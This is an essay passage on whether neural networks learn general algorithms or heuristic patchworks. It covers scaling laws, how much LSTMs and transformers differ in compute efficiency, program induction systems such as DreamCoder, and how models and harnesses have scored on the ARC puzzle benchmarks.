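The failure with gravity is less serious than it seems, because orbits can be predicted without a law of gravity. Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa's transformer received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing indicated which tokens were close together in space. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A transformer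 with a context of 100 positions then encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.

When they let it look back over only two positions, the result was reversed. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. If r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions and the time step Δt is short, the next position is roughly

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt²,

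where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The network now encoded the force almost perfectly.

The Newtonian network made worse long-range predictions than the Keplerian one, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. So lower error doesn't always lead towards the deeper law, which is a problem for Gwern's argument that the last small reductions in error bring understanding. It is also a problem for Skalse, since an ellipse is a general rule and not a bag of tricks. Liu and colleagues found the forces and ellipses with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal numbers. A probe can show that a network encodes a quantity, but not that the network uses it.

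### A very large table of small circuits

Some people think the patchwork findings describe language models as a whole. One argument for this, from an online discussion among alignment researchers, is based on the models' limited depth. GPT-3's layers are 12,288 numbers wide, and adding up that many products in pairs takes 14 rounds. Each layer does this a few times, so one pass through the model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, but an enormous number in parallel. The model would then be something like a lookup table of short circuits, stored on top of one another in the same weights, with a quick parallel process picking the ones that suit the problem. The proposer thinks this fits how language models tackle hard problems, trying one strategy after another and seldom using the details of a failure to build a better one.

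A commenter suggested that gradient descent might produce such a thing, even though evolution produced brains that learn, because the two processes select for different things. Evolution keeps random changes that help over a lifetime, which favours mechanisms useful in many situations, whereas gradient descent favours whatever first helps on the examples at hand. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had tested it, and evolution has mostly produced animals with narrow abilities.

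The claim about depth is sound and fits the theorems that confine a single pass to TC⁰, but it doesn't establish what the short circuits contain. Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric algorithm, for example, fits in one layer. Other commenters objected that the weights have far less room for overlapping circuits than the argument assumes, and that circuits that feed into one another can form any program. The proposer conceded that written reasoning allows vastly more sequential steps, and hadn't worked out how that affects the argument.

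### The microprocessor

Furman replies to such evidence that the tools may be at fault, drawing on a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording. They examined the MOS 6502, the chip family behind early Atari games, as neuroscientists examine a brain. They recorded the activity of individual transistors and removed them one at a time to see which games still ran. Some transistors were essential to one game but not to others, although no transistor is dedicated to a particular game. The same transistor may help to keep the score, draw a character and play a sound. The methods never revealed the programs, which are organised at a higher level than transistors.

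Switching off the units of one heuristic is uncomfortably similar to removing transistors. Feucht and colleagues' result also gives Furman some support, since they found a shared mechanism partly because earlier work had led them to look for circles. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* suggests that different tracing tools may split up the same mechanism in different ways.

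Many researchers assumed that single units were the wrong things to examine, and trained extra networks to extract cleaner features from them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the units themselves can describe a language model's computations just as compactly. If the units are a reasonable place to look, their messiness is somewhat stronger evidence that the network's program is messy, though the program could still be organised at a higher level.

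Some tests don't depend on finding the right level. Inserting a new cartridge is enough to show that an Atari console is a general machine. The equivalent for a network is to test it outside the range of its training. A set of rules like "the result is between 150 and 180" needs about 33 ranges to cover answers up to 1,000 and about 33,000 to cover answers up to a million, whereas a carrying procedure stays the same size. So if a model contains a patchwork of such rules, its accuracy should drop where training examples are sparse, and further training should repair it one region at a time. If it contains the procedure, its accuracy should hold up until it runs out of precision or steps. Vafa's test with new tasks works on the same principle. Copying an intermediate result from one problem into another, as Feucht and colleagues did, requires intervening inside the network, but its success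 is hard to explain if each task has its own tricks.

A patchwork could pass some of these tests. School addition relies on a small memorised table, as Cannell pointed out, and a computer is made of gates whose tables have at most four rows. People also use rules of thumb for most of what they do quickly, and reason by combining them. The important question is whether a system can combine its pieces in ways that its training didn't cover. Llama-3.1-8B often fails at this. Many of the month questions it got wrong were like "twenty months after October", where the answer is June. In 63% of Feucht and colleagues' tests on such questions, the model correctly computed the sum (here 30, since October is month 10) but failed to turn it into a month. It also couldn't find remainders on division by 12 when the researchers asked for them directly.

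## Whether scale makes up for a weaker architecture

If training searches a space that contains every circuit intelligence needs, a weaker architecture should still find the right circuits, but it will need more compute. This is roughly what Cannell expects and Ruthenis denies. Cannell's view matters a lot if the weaker architecture needs a fixed multiple of the compute, but much less if that multiple keeps growing as networks get bigger.

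### Constants and exponents

Language models improve so regularly that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to many training runs and use it to compare designs. A common version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, or average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other numbers come from the fit.

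Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute C has to trade a bigger network against more text. With the best trade, the formula reduces to

L = E + kC^(−η).

*Truncate or Not?* (2026) puts η at about 0.056 for the transformers it studied. At that value, halving the excess loss (the part above E) takes about 240,000 times as much compute. With a hundred times as much compute, the best split is about 13 times as many weights and 7.5 times as much text.

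A better architecture may lower the constant k, which saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, or it may raise the exponent η, in which case the saving grows without limit as scale increases. The table uses invented figures to compare an old design, whose exponent is 0.05, with two new ones. One has the same exponent but needs a tenth of the compute. The other has an exponent of 0.06 and matches the old design at 10¹⁵ operations.

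| Operations the new design uses | The old design needs, if only the constant differs | The old design needs, if the exponent differs |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ (10 times as many) | 10¹⁵ (the same) |
| 10²⁰ | 10²¹ (10 times) | 10²¹ (10 times) |
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ (10 times) | 10²⁷ (100 times) |

Anyone who tested these designs only at 10¹⁵ operations would throw away the one with the better exponent.

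An architecture can also have a higher floor E. A network that reads only ten tokens at a time can't use the eleventh, however big it is, so no amount of compute will close the gap. If two architectures have the same floor, scale can make up for the weaker one, but if their exponents differ, the scale required soon becomes impractical.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the standard network for language before the transformer. It is a recurrent design that stores information about the text in a fixed-size set of numbers. Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared the two in the 2020 paper that made scaling laws well known. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. A transformer can use any earlier token directly, so its predictions kept improving further into the passage.

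Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap between LSTMs and transformers changes with scale. They trained transformers of up to 29 million weights and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rate for each family, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, and fitted a power law to the best runs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute available in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

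Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360 at 2023 levels of compute. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between weights and data contributed another 3.7, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else they included. Most of the apparent progress after 2017 came from the transformer, introduced that year, because its advantage grew with compute.

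Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who had stayed with LSTMs would have been about three years behind in 2017 and, even with the factor of 352, only about four years behind in 2023, which is rather close to Cannell's picture. The delay would be longer if compute grew more slowly. The developer would also need more text, about 13 times as much if LSTMs divide compute between model size and data the way transformers do, and that much may not be available.

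These results are extrapolated a long way, since GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues used single-layer LSTMs, which did better than two-layer ones at the sizes they checked, and they didn't test later variants such as xLSTM. Some earlier studies they cite found little difference in scaling exponents between architectures, although Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech. The direction of the result is therefore fairly reliable for these two architectures, but a figure like 352 could be far off.

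In a broader comparison of ten architectures, Tay and colleagues (2022) found that the best one could change with scale. So the problem of the discarded design in the table above also occurs in practice.

Images give a better example in favor of scaling. *The Scaling Hypothesis* pointed out in 2020 that fully connected networks work surprisingly well on many tasks at scale, although they lack the built-in bias that suits convolutional networks to images. In 2023, Bachmann and colleagues trained fully connected networks on millions of photographs and then adapted them to CIFAR-10, where they reached about 95% accuracy. That is far higher than such networks reach when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, though still below the best image architectures. Extra compute helped most when most of it went to more examples and less to more weights. That is what one would expect if data were making up for the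 missing bias, and it means that scale can substitute for design only where the data exist.

### Designs since the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern transformer with a "retro" one that lacked four improvements made since 2017. The two had nearly identical scaling exponents. The choice between two common optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, also made about the same difference at every scale. Together, all the changes with a constant effect reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and most reduced it by less than a factor of two. Much of the work on architecture since 2017 therefore fits Cannell's claim.

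Better data has helped more than better model recipes, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained networks on combinations of them. For networks trained with 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times more compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times more. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent of each other. The scores came from ten fairly easy sets of questions.

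Patel and Han think newer model designs mattered mainly because they made it possible to use large amounts of compute. As networks grow, gradients can explode or vanish, and memory can run out. A comparison at 10¹⁹ operations doesn't measure this benefit, because even the old recipe trains without trouble at that scale. The benefit also complicates the idea of trading design for scale, since reaching large scale requires some of the design improvements.

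Mixture of experts, a change adopted since 2017, may have altered the exponent. It divides parts of a network into many blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, so the network can hold more weights without a matching increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger savings, one of 7-fold at 10²² operations and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

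Looped transformers, which reuse a block of layers, are a more direct test, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems suggest that this change helps with long inputs. The early results were discouraging. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared looped and ordinary transformers with the same total depth and equal compute. Models that applied their block four times had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). In *Truncate or Not?*, the best looped model matched an ordinary one while using 31.6% fewer weights but 3.1% more compute. The formula fitted in that paper gives every model the same exponent, so it couldn't have revealed a gap that widens with scale.

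*SMELT* (2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each architecture and got a more favourable result. Its looped model is a mixture of experts that runs the middle half of its layers twice. The paper compared looped and ordinary models at four sizes of up to 54 billion weights, with compute per token, number of weights and memory use nearly equal. The looped model's loss fell faster with compute, and it needed 6.8% to 18.0% less compute to reach the same loss. This is some evidence that looping improves the exponent, at sizes far beyond those of the LSTM experiments, though the saving is still far smaller than the one the transformer brought.

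### The acceleration of 2026

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, a view close to Sutskever's. The paper, which OpenAI published in November 2026, also gave the first public figures for the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text before any further training on tasks. The loss was measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluator METR that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

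If compute grows at a steady rate, a scaling law predicts that the yearly drops in loss will slowly shrink, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining excess loss.

More compute could produce such a jump only if compute had been growing slowly beforehand. With a fixed method, and while the excess loss stays roughly the same size, the loss falls in proportion to the growth in the logarithm of compute, so the logarithm must grow 7.1 times as fast for the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing 4.1-fold a year, it would have had to start growing about 22,000-fold a year, which is not feasible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, 18-fold a year would be enough.

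gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had indeed failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that came out around the time of the jump as two years of research progress coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then used the compute it had available in a few quick steps. gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right. It fits the calculation well, and it gives methods a large share of the credit along with compute.

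The measurement could also explain part of the pattern. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide progress made before 2026, but it wouldn't produce the later fall unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole curve's shape was an artefact. The blog doubts this, although OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small.

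Public research shows no matching burst of better methods. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected records of algorithmic efficiency on seven problems, including training a small language model and training an image classifier for CIFAR-10. None showed a clear acceleration. But a record on a small fixed task would not reflect any method that helps only at large scale, and companies keep many of their methods private.

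Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a measurement that would help separate the effect of scale from that of better methods. A company would use its newest methods to train a model with the previous year's compute, then see how much compute the older methods need for the same result. Applied to OpenAI's models, this would show how much of the improvement was possible without extra scale. If most of it was, then scaling up a fixed design explains only a small part of OpenAI's fastest progress in pretraining. Even then, the improvement might have come from better data or optimisers rather than the architecture.

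The longer record is also hard to explain by scale alone. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from other kinds of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that turn out well. Kaplan (2026), writing from Anthropic's side in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise says that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not what reinforcement learning adds. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but it uses it on a different training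 signal, and the improvement came from choosing that signal.

### Does capability track compute?

In 2022 Cannell put the scaling side's case in its most quantitative form. He claimed that the intelligence of the best networks, natural or artificial, is simply proportional to

P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations per cycle and T is the number of cycles of learning. For an animal, P covers a lifetime. His list of systems runs from a roundworm, at 10¹¹ operations, to a human brain, at 10²⁵. Here are some of the entries between and including the bee and the human:

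| System | Learning operations, by Cannell's estimate |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ |
| CLIP, an image network from 2021 | 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10²⁴ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ |

The ranking is sensible. Cannell used it to forecast that AI would become roughly as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, which seemed early to many people in 2022 but seems much less so now that AI systems are solving famous open problems.

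Still, the list is too coarse to show much about architecture, because it would look much the same whether architecture made a hundredfold difference or none. It covers 14 powers of ten, and Cannell allows an error of about one power of ten in his figures for brains. The 77-fold gap between an LSTM and a transformer is less than two powers of ten.

Comparing two models trained with similar compute gives a sharper test. In September 2026 the company Magic reported, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, that it had matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the compute, which is around half of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Cannell's formula would therefore rank Magic's model slightly below GPT-3, even though its reported loss matches that of one of the best open models of 2026. The reduction in compute also varied with the material, from about 45-fold on research papers to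 127-fold on mathematical reasoning.

Cannell has an answer, because he limits the claim to architectures and learning methods that are efficient and "sufficiently flexible". Some limit is necessary, since his own list includes Ethereum mining, which had used 5,000 times as many operations as a human brain and learned nothing, much like the random-number generator that Ruthenis proposed. The LSTM is a harder case, because it was the leading network for language in 2015 and few people would have called it inflexible. If it counts as sufficiently flexible, capability isn't proportional to compute, since the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. If it doesn't count, nobody could have known which architectures the claim covered until someone had scaled up a better one.

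Cannell would probably not be very troubled by this. He said that progress might need new algorithms, and that GPT-3 was more than a larger version of earlier recurrent networks. He thinks ideas are easy to come by, but the hardware to test them is expensive. Forethought gives a good reason to agree. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, which researchers could hardly miss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers took until 2022 to correct the balance between weights and data partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge. More compute makes a better design easier to recognise, which weakens Lin's worry that no feasible search would find the right one. Somebody still has to propose the design, so this is a reason to think that scale helps people find better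 architectures, but not that it makes up for weaker ones.

It also works only for designs whose advantage appears in the loss. Average loss on ordinary text poorly measures the generalisation from few examples that Skalse cares about. *SMELT* found that looping improved results on practical tests more than the loss predicted. The benefit was largest on code, and it grew with the length of the text and the number of examples in the prompt.

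## Reasoning over restricted hypotheses, in program search and in trained models

After a user shortens two or three names in a column by hand, Microsoft Excel can often shorten the rest correctly. It does this by program induction, which explicitly searches the programs in a chosen language for one that reproduces the examples. In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Skalse cites such systems as generalising far better than deep learning from very little data, sometimes only about five examples.

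### Shortening names

Take a language with ten pieces: the first, second and last words of the input, the initial of each of those words, and four symbols (comma, full stop, space and hyphen). A program is a row of pieces, and its output is whatever they give when joined together. Suppose the data are

Alan Turing → Turing, A.
Grace Brewster Hopper → Hopper, G.

There are 10⁵ = 100,000 programs of five pieces and 11,110 shorter ones. Only two of them turn "Alan Turing" into "Turing, A.", and they differ only in whether they take the second word or the last as the surname. Hopper's example includes a middle name, so only the program that takes the last word gets it right. That program also works on names of six words, although neither example has more than three.

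Learning theory offers a guarantee for this kind of search. Suppose a learner considers H hypotheses and picks any that fits n random examples. With a probability of at least 95%, it will be wrong on less than 10% of new inputs once

n ≥ (ln H + ln 20) / 0.1.

| Longest program allowed | Number of programs | Time to try them all, at a million a second | Examples that guarantee under 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
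| 5 pieces | 111,110 | 0.1 seconds | 147 |
| 10 pieces | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 3 hours | 262 |
| 20 pieces | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 million years | 492 |

The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, but the amount of computation needed for the search grows exponentially. Two examples were enough here, rather than 147, because nearly every wrong program produces an obviously wrong string. Program induction therefore uses less data but more computation, and people who build such systems work mostly on shrinking the search.

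### Three systems

Inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, looks for logical rules with variables. One such rule is that A is an ancestor of B if A is a parent of some C and C is an ancestor of B. Add the rule that parents are ancestors, and the pair works on family trees of any depth. Metagol, the system Skalse has mostly used, keeps the search manageable by allowing only a few shapes of rule. If there are m shapes, each linking three relations chosen from p, then n rules can go together in at most

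(mp³)ⁿ

ways. With two shapes and ten relations, that is 2,000 for one rule, 4 million for two and 3 × 10¹⁶ for five.

Program induction can also handle images if the language suits them. In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied it to handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Their method, Bayesian program learning, treats a character as a program for drawing it, made of pen strokes and the ways they join. The system learned from 30 of the alphabets which strokes and joins are common. It was then given one example each of 20 unfamiliar characters and had to identify which of them another person had drawn. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, against 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a convolutional network. The comparison isn't quite even, because the system had also trained on recordings of how people moved the pen. The system's language is also limited to describing handwriting.

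DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, expands its language as it solves problems. It finds parts that recur in its solutions and adds them to the language as new pieces. It also trains a neural network to predict which pieces a problem needs. In the names example, it might merge "initial of the first word" and "full stop" into one piece. The target program would then consist of four pieces chosen from 11, which makes 14,641 candidates instead of 100,000. On 108 text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% after it. It also built a program for sorting lists. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search in the original language would have taken more than 10⁷² years to find that program.

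### A smaller space or a stronger preference?

A commenter on Skalse's essay said that inductive logic programming generalises well because it works in a much more restricted hypothesis space. The commenter thought the real world is too messy for that space, so the method might help a deep-learning system as a calculator helps a person, but couldn't replace it.

Skalse doubted the premise and expected these systems to have, if anything, the larger hypothesis space. That is plausible for a language whose rules can refer to themselves, since a short program can then handle inputs of any length. He attributed the good generalisation to a much stronger simplicity bias, and the failure on large problems to the computation the search requires. The commenter replied that a hypothesis penalised heavily enough is effectively excluded. There is probably a logical formula for whether a picture shows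 a cat, but no such learner will ever find it, and the commenter saw this as a trade-off for good generalisation.

To try both explanations on the names, we can add all 52 upper- and lower-case letters to the language as constants, so that a program can spell out any English word. Ten programs now fit the Turing example, including one that writes "Turing, A." letter by letter whatever the input. After the Hopper example, only the original program is left, so the bigger space didn't harm generalisation, as Skalse would expect. But there are now 916 million five-piece programs, about 9,000 times as many as before, which is the commenter's point. The two explanations differ mainly for a learner with unlimited computing power.

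A small space isn't enough in any case. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it leaves every number alone, so that 0 goes to 0. This guess belongs to the class of functions ax + b, which has only 361 members. But

x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

fits the data too, sends 0 to 9, and belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361 members. Both classes are equally safe against overfitting. Learning theory can't tell us which one contains the truth, so somebody who picks a small language of hypotheses has to be right about more than its size.

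Messy data make that hard. If someone mistypes the second example as "Hoper, G.", no program in the language fits. The search can allow some errors, but then almost-right programs become candidates alongside the right one. Real names also have exceptions. Library catalogues file Ludwig van Beethoven under B and Martin Van Buren under V, and no program made of our ten pieces gets both right. Handling each exception makes the program longer, and each extra piece multiplies the number of possible programs by ten. In a photograph of a cat, almost all of the data is messy in these ways.

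### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test for learning from a few examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge and its experience. Without that adjustment, a system could score highly just by practising. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. No two puzzles share a rule, but all the rules draw on basic notions such as objects, counting and movement. Chollet thought that deep learning mostly interpolates between examples it has seen, and he expected ARC to require a search over programs, guided by neural networks.

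Explicit search won the first ARC contest, in 2020, when the best entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) traces what followed. Neural networks were first used to guide the search, in an adaptation of DreamCoder. In 2023 some contestants began to train a network further on each puzzle while solving it, which became known as test-time training. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, replaced the original in 2025. It left out the puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of its puzzles combine several rules.

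Test-time training needs more data than a puzzle contains, so contestants generate more. Given three example pairs, they can hide each in turn and train the network to produce it from the other two, which gives three problems. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of each problem, and permuting the nine colours other than the black background multiplies that by 362,880, for a total of about 8.7 million. This augmentation assumes that rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids makes no difference, and it adds no facts about the hidden rule, so the designer has again supplied a bias by hand.

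Very small networks do surprisingly well with this kind of help. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and repeatedly revises a draft answer, scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contests. Vakde gets almost the same scores in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* with a small transformer trained from random weights for an hour and a half on the puzzles themselves.

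Search without any network has improved too. Case and Danger describe AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It evolves programs that compress a puzzle's examples and uses hand-written pattern-matchers to steer the evolution. AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When they combined it with the winning neural entry of 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

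| Method | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, with no network | Public | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| Best contest entry of 2025 | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model | Semi-private | 42.4% | $0.45 |
| Best contest entry of 2026 | Private | 91.3% | Not reported |

The 2025 figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and those for the open model from *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Yi-Chia Chen's December result. Three other teams also passed 85%, and a network of only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The puzzle sets differ, so small gaps in the table mean little, but AlexNot has by far the lowest price per solved puzzle.

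### Answers or programs from the same model

The entries in these contests differ in too many ways to show whether writing programs helps. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only what it had to produce. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In one condition, the model produced the output grid directly, and the researchers took a majority vote over 12 samples. In the other, it wrote programs using a library of 91 grid functions, and the researchers tested each program on the puzzle's examples and submitted the best two.

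Direct answers solved 93 puzzles. Programs solved at most 68, even with an evolutionary search to improve them, though they solved seven that direct answers missed. The direct condition used somewhat more model calls, and the public puzzles may have been in the model's training data. But with a newer Gemini model, direct answers' lead grew to more than 30 puzzles.

The gap arose because the program search could easily find programs that fit the examples but had trouble choosing among them, as with the two classes of 361 functions. It found at least one program that reproduced every example on 106 of the 120 puzzles, but on at least 38 of those, it still submitted a wrong answer to the test. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that a puzzle's examples are consistent with more than one rule, and that people settle on one by their sense of which rules are natural. If so, a model trained on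 a lot of human text may have the better bias for these puzzles, and a check against three examples can't replace that bias.

Restricting the language didn't help much either. The model's unrefined programs solved more puzzles at every budget when it wrote ordinary Python than when it used the restricted language of 91 functions. The restricted language was better suited to evolutionary editing, which nearly closed the gap at a budget of two programs. ARC Prize reports that one team's code-writing agent did worse with hand-crafted tools in a 2026 contest on a later set of puzzles.

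Programs did have one clear advantage in that a computer can check them without calling the model again. Two programs from the model, followed by an evolutionary search with no further model calls, solved 9.2 more puzzles than the two programs alone. The same search solved none without a language model. AlexNot's score amounts to 16 of the same 120 puzzles, so search can solve some puzzles without a language model, but AlexNot's search relied on Case and Danger's pattern-matchers to predict which programs were worth trying.

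### A circuit that weighs hypotheses

So far, the learner that searches over hypotheses and the network that gradient descent trains have been separate things. They needn't be. Imagine a generator that picks a program at random and shows its output to a network one bit at a time. Three times out of four it picks a program that prints 0000, and otherwise one that prints 0011. After two zeros, nothing in the data reveals which program is running. If the network gives the next 0 a probability of q, its average loss is

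−¾ log q − ¼ log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = ¾. That is the answer from Bayes' rule, so a network that trains only to predict gets pushed towards weighing the two programs correctly. Now let the generator choose programs for a universal computer by tossing a coin for each bit. A program of k bits turns up with probability 2^(−k), and the predictor with the lowest loss is Solomonoff induction.

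In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained several kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, on the output of random programs. They also proved that the best predictor for such data approaches Solomonoff's as the limits on the programs' time and memory loosen. Larger networks predicted better, and the training carried over to some other families of sequences. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor, so the researchers could compare the networks only with a bound on its loss. The transformers also lost accuracy on sequences longer than those in training, which is a known problem with transformers.

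Such a network adapts to a new sequence while its weights stay fixed, so two hypothesis classes are involved. The first is the set of functions the architecture can express, which gradient descent searches slowly, using a huge amount of data. The second is the set of rules the trained circuit can recognise in a sequence, and the circuit may need only a few symbols to choose among them. Skalse's complaint that networks generalise poorly from few examples concerns the first search. The circuit produced by that search may still learn quickly.

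Chollet could therefore be right that general intelligence requires reasoning over a narrow, well-chosen set of hypotheses, and scaled-up training could still be how we get it. But a circuit of fixed depth can consider only rules it can apply in a few steps. To try a longer program, a model has to write the steps down or run the program outside the network.

### Proposals and checks

The simplest way to run a program somewhere else is to let a language model write it and a computer test it. This can take far fewer tries than random guessing. Suppose the target is a program of 20 pieces in our ten-piece language. Random guessing finds it about once in 10²⁰ tries. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 0.8 finds it about once in 87 tries, since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.0115. The model can therefore be wrong nearly 99% of the time and still be useful, as long as a fast, reliable test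 rejects its mistakes.

Ryan Greenblatt used this method on the original ARC puzzles in 2024, sampling thousands of Python programs per puzzle from GPT-4o and keeping those that reproduced the examples. Around the same time, Romera-Paredes and colleagues built a system called FunSearch that applied it to open problems. One of its programs constructed a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line (in arithmetic modulo 3). The previous record was 496.

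ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests whether a system can gather the examples for itself. It consists of small video games with no instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the objects are, what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares how many actions a system uses with how many people need. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

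By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had greatly raised existing models' scores with software called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. Schema also reran the games the model had done badly on and kept the better score, but that can hardly explain an 82-point difference.

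OpenAI thought that part of the trouble came from the standard test, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when the company kept that reasoning and let the model condense long histories.

A later model, GPT-6 Astra, reasoned explicitly about a game's rules without special software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it turned each game into a compact symbolic model in its notes, using its own shorthand for objects, lengths and planned moves. With its earlier reasoning preserved between moves, it scored 99.9% at a cost of about $19,000. In another run under those conditions, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient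 even after AI could finish the games.

These experiments let us split the credit a little, because in each pair the weights are the same:

| Model and puzzles | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, ARC-AGI-2 | 22.8% | 42.4% | More written reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public | 13.3% | 95.4% | Explicit rules, tested as a program |
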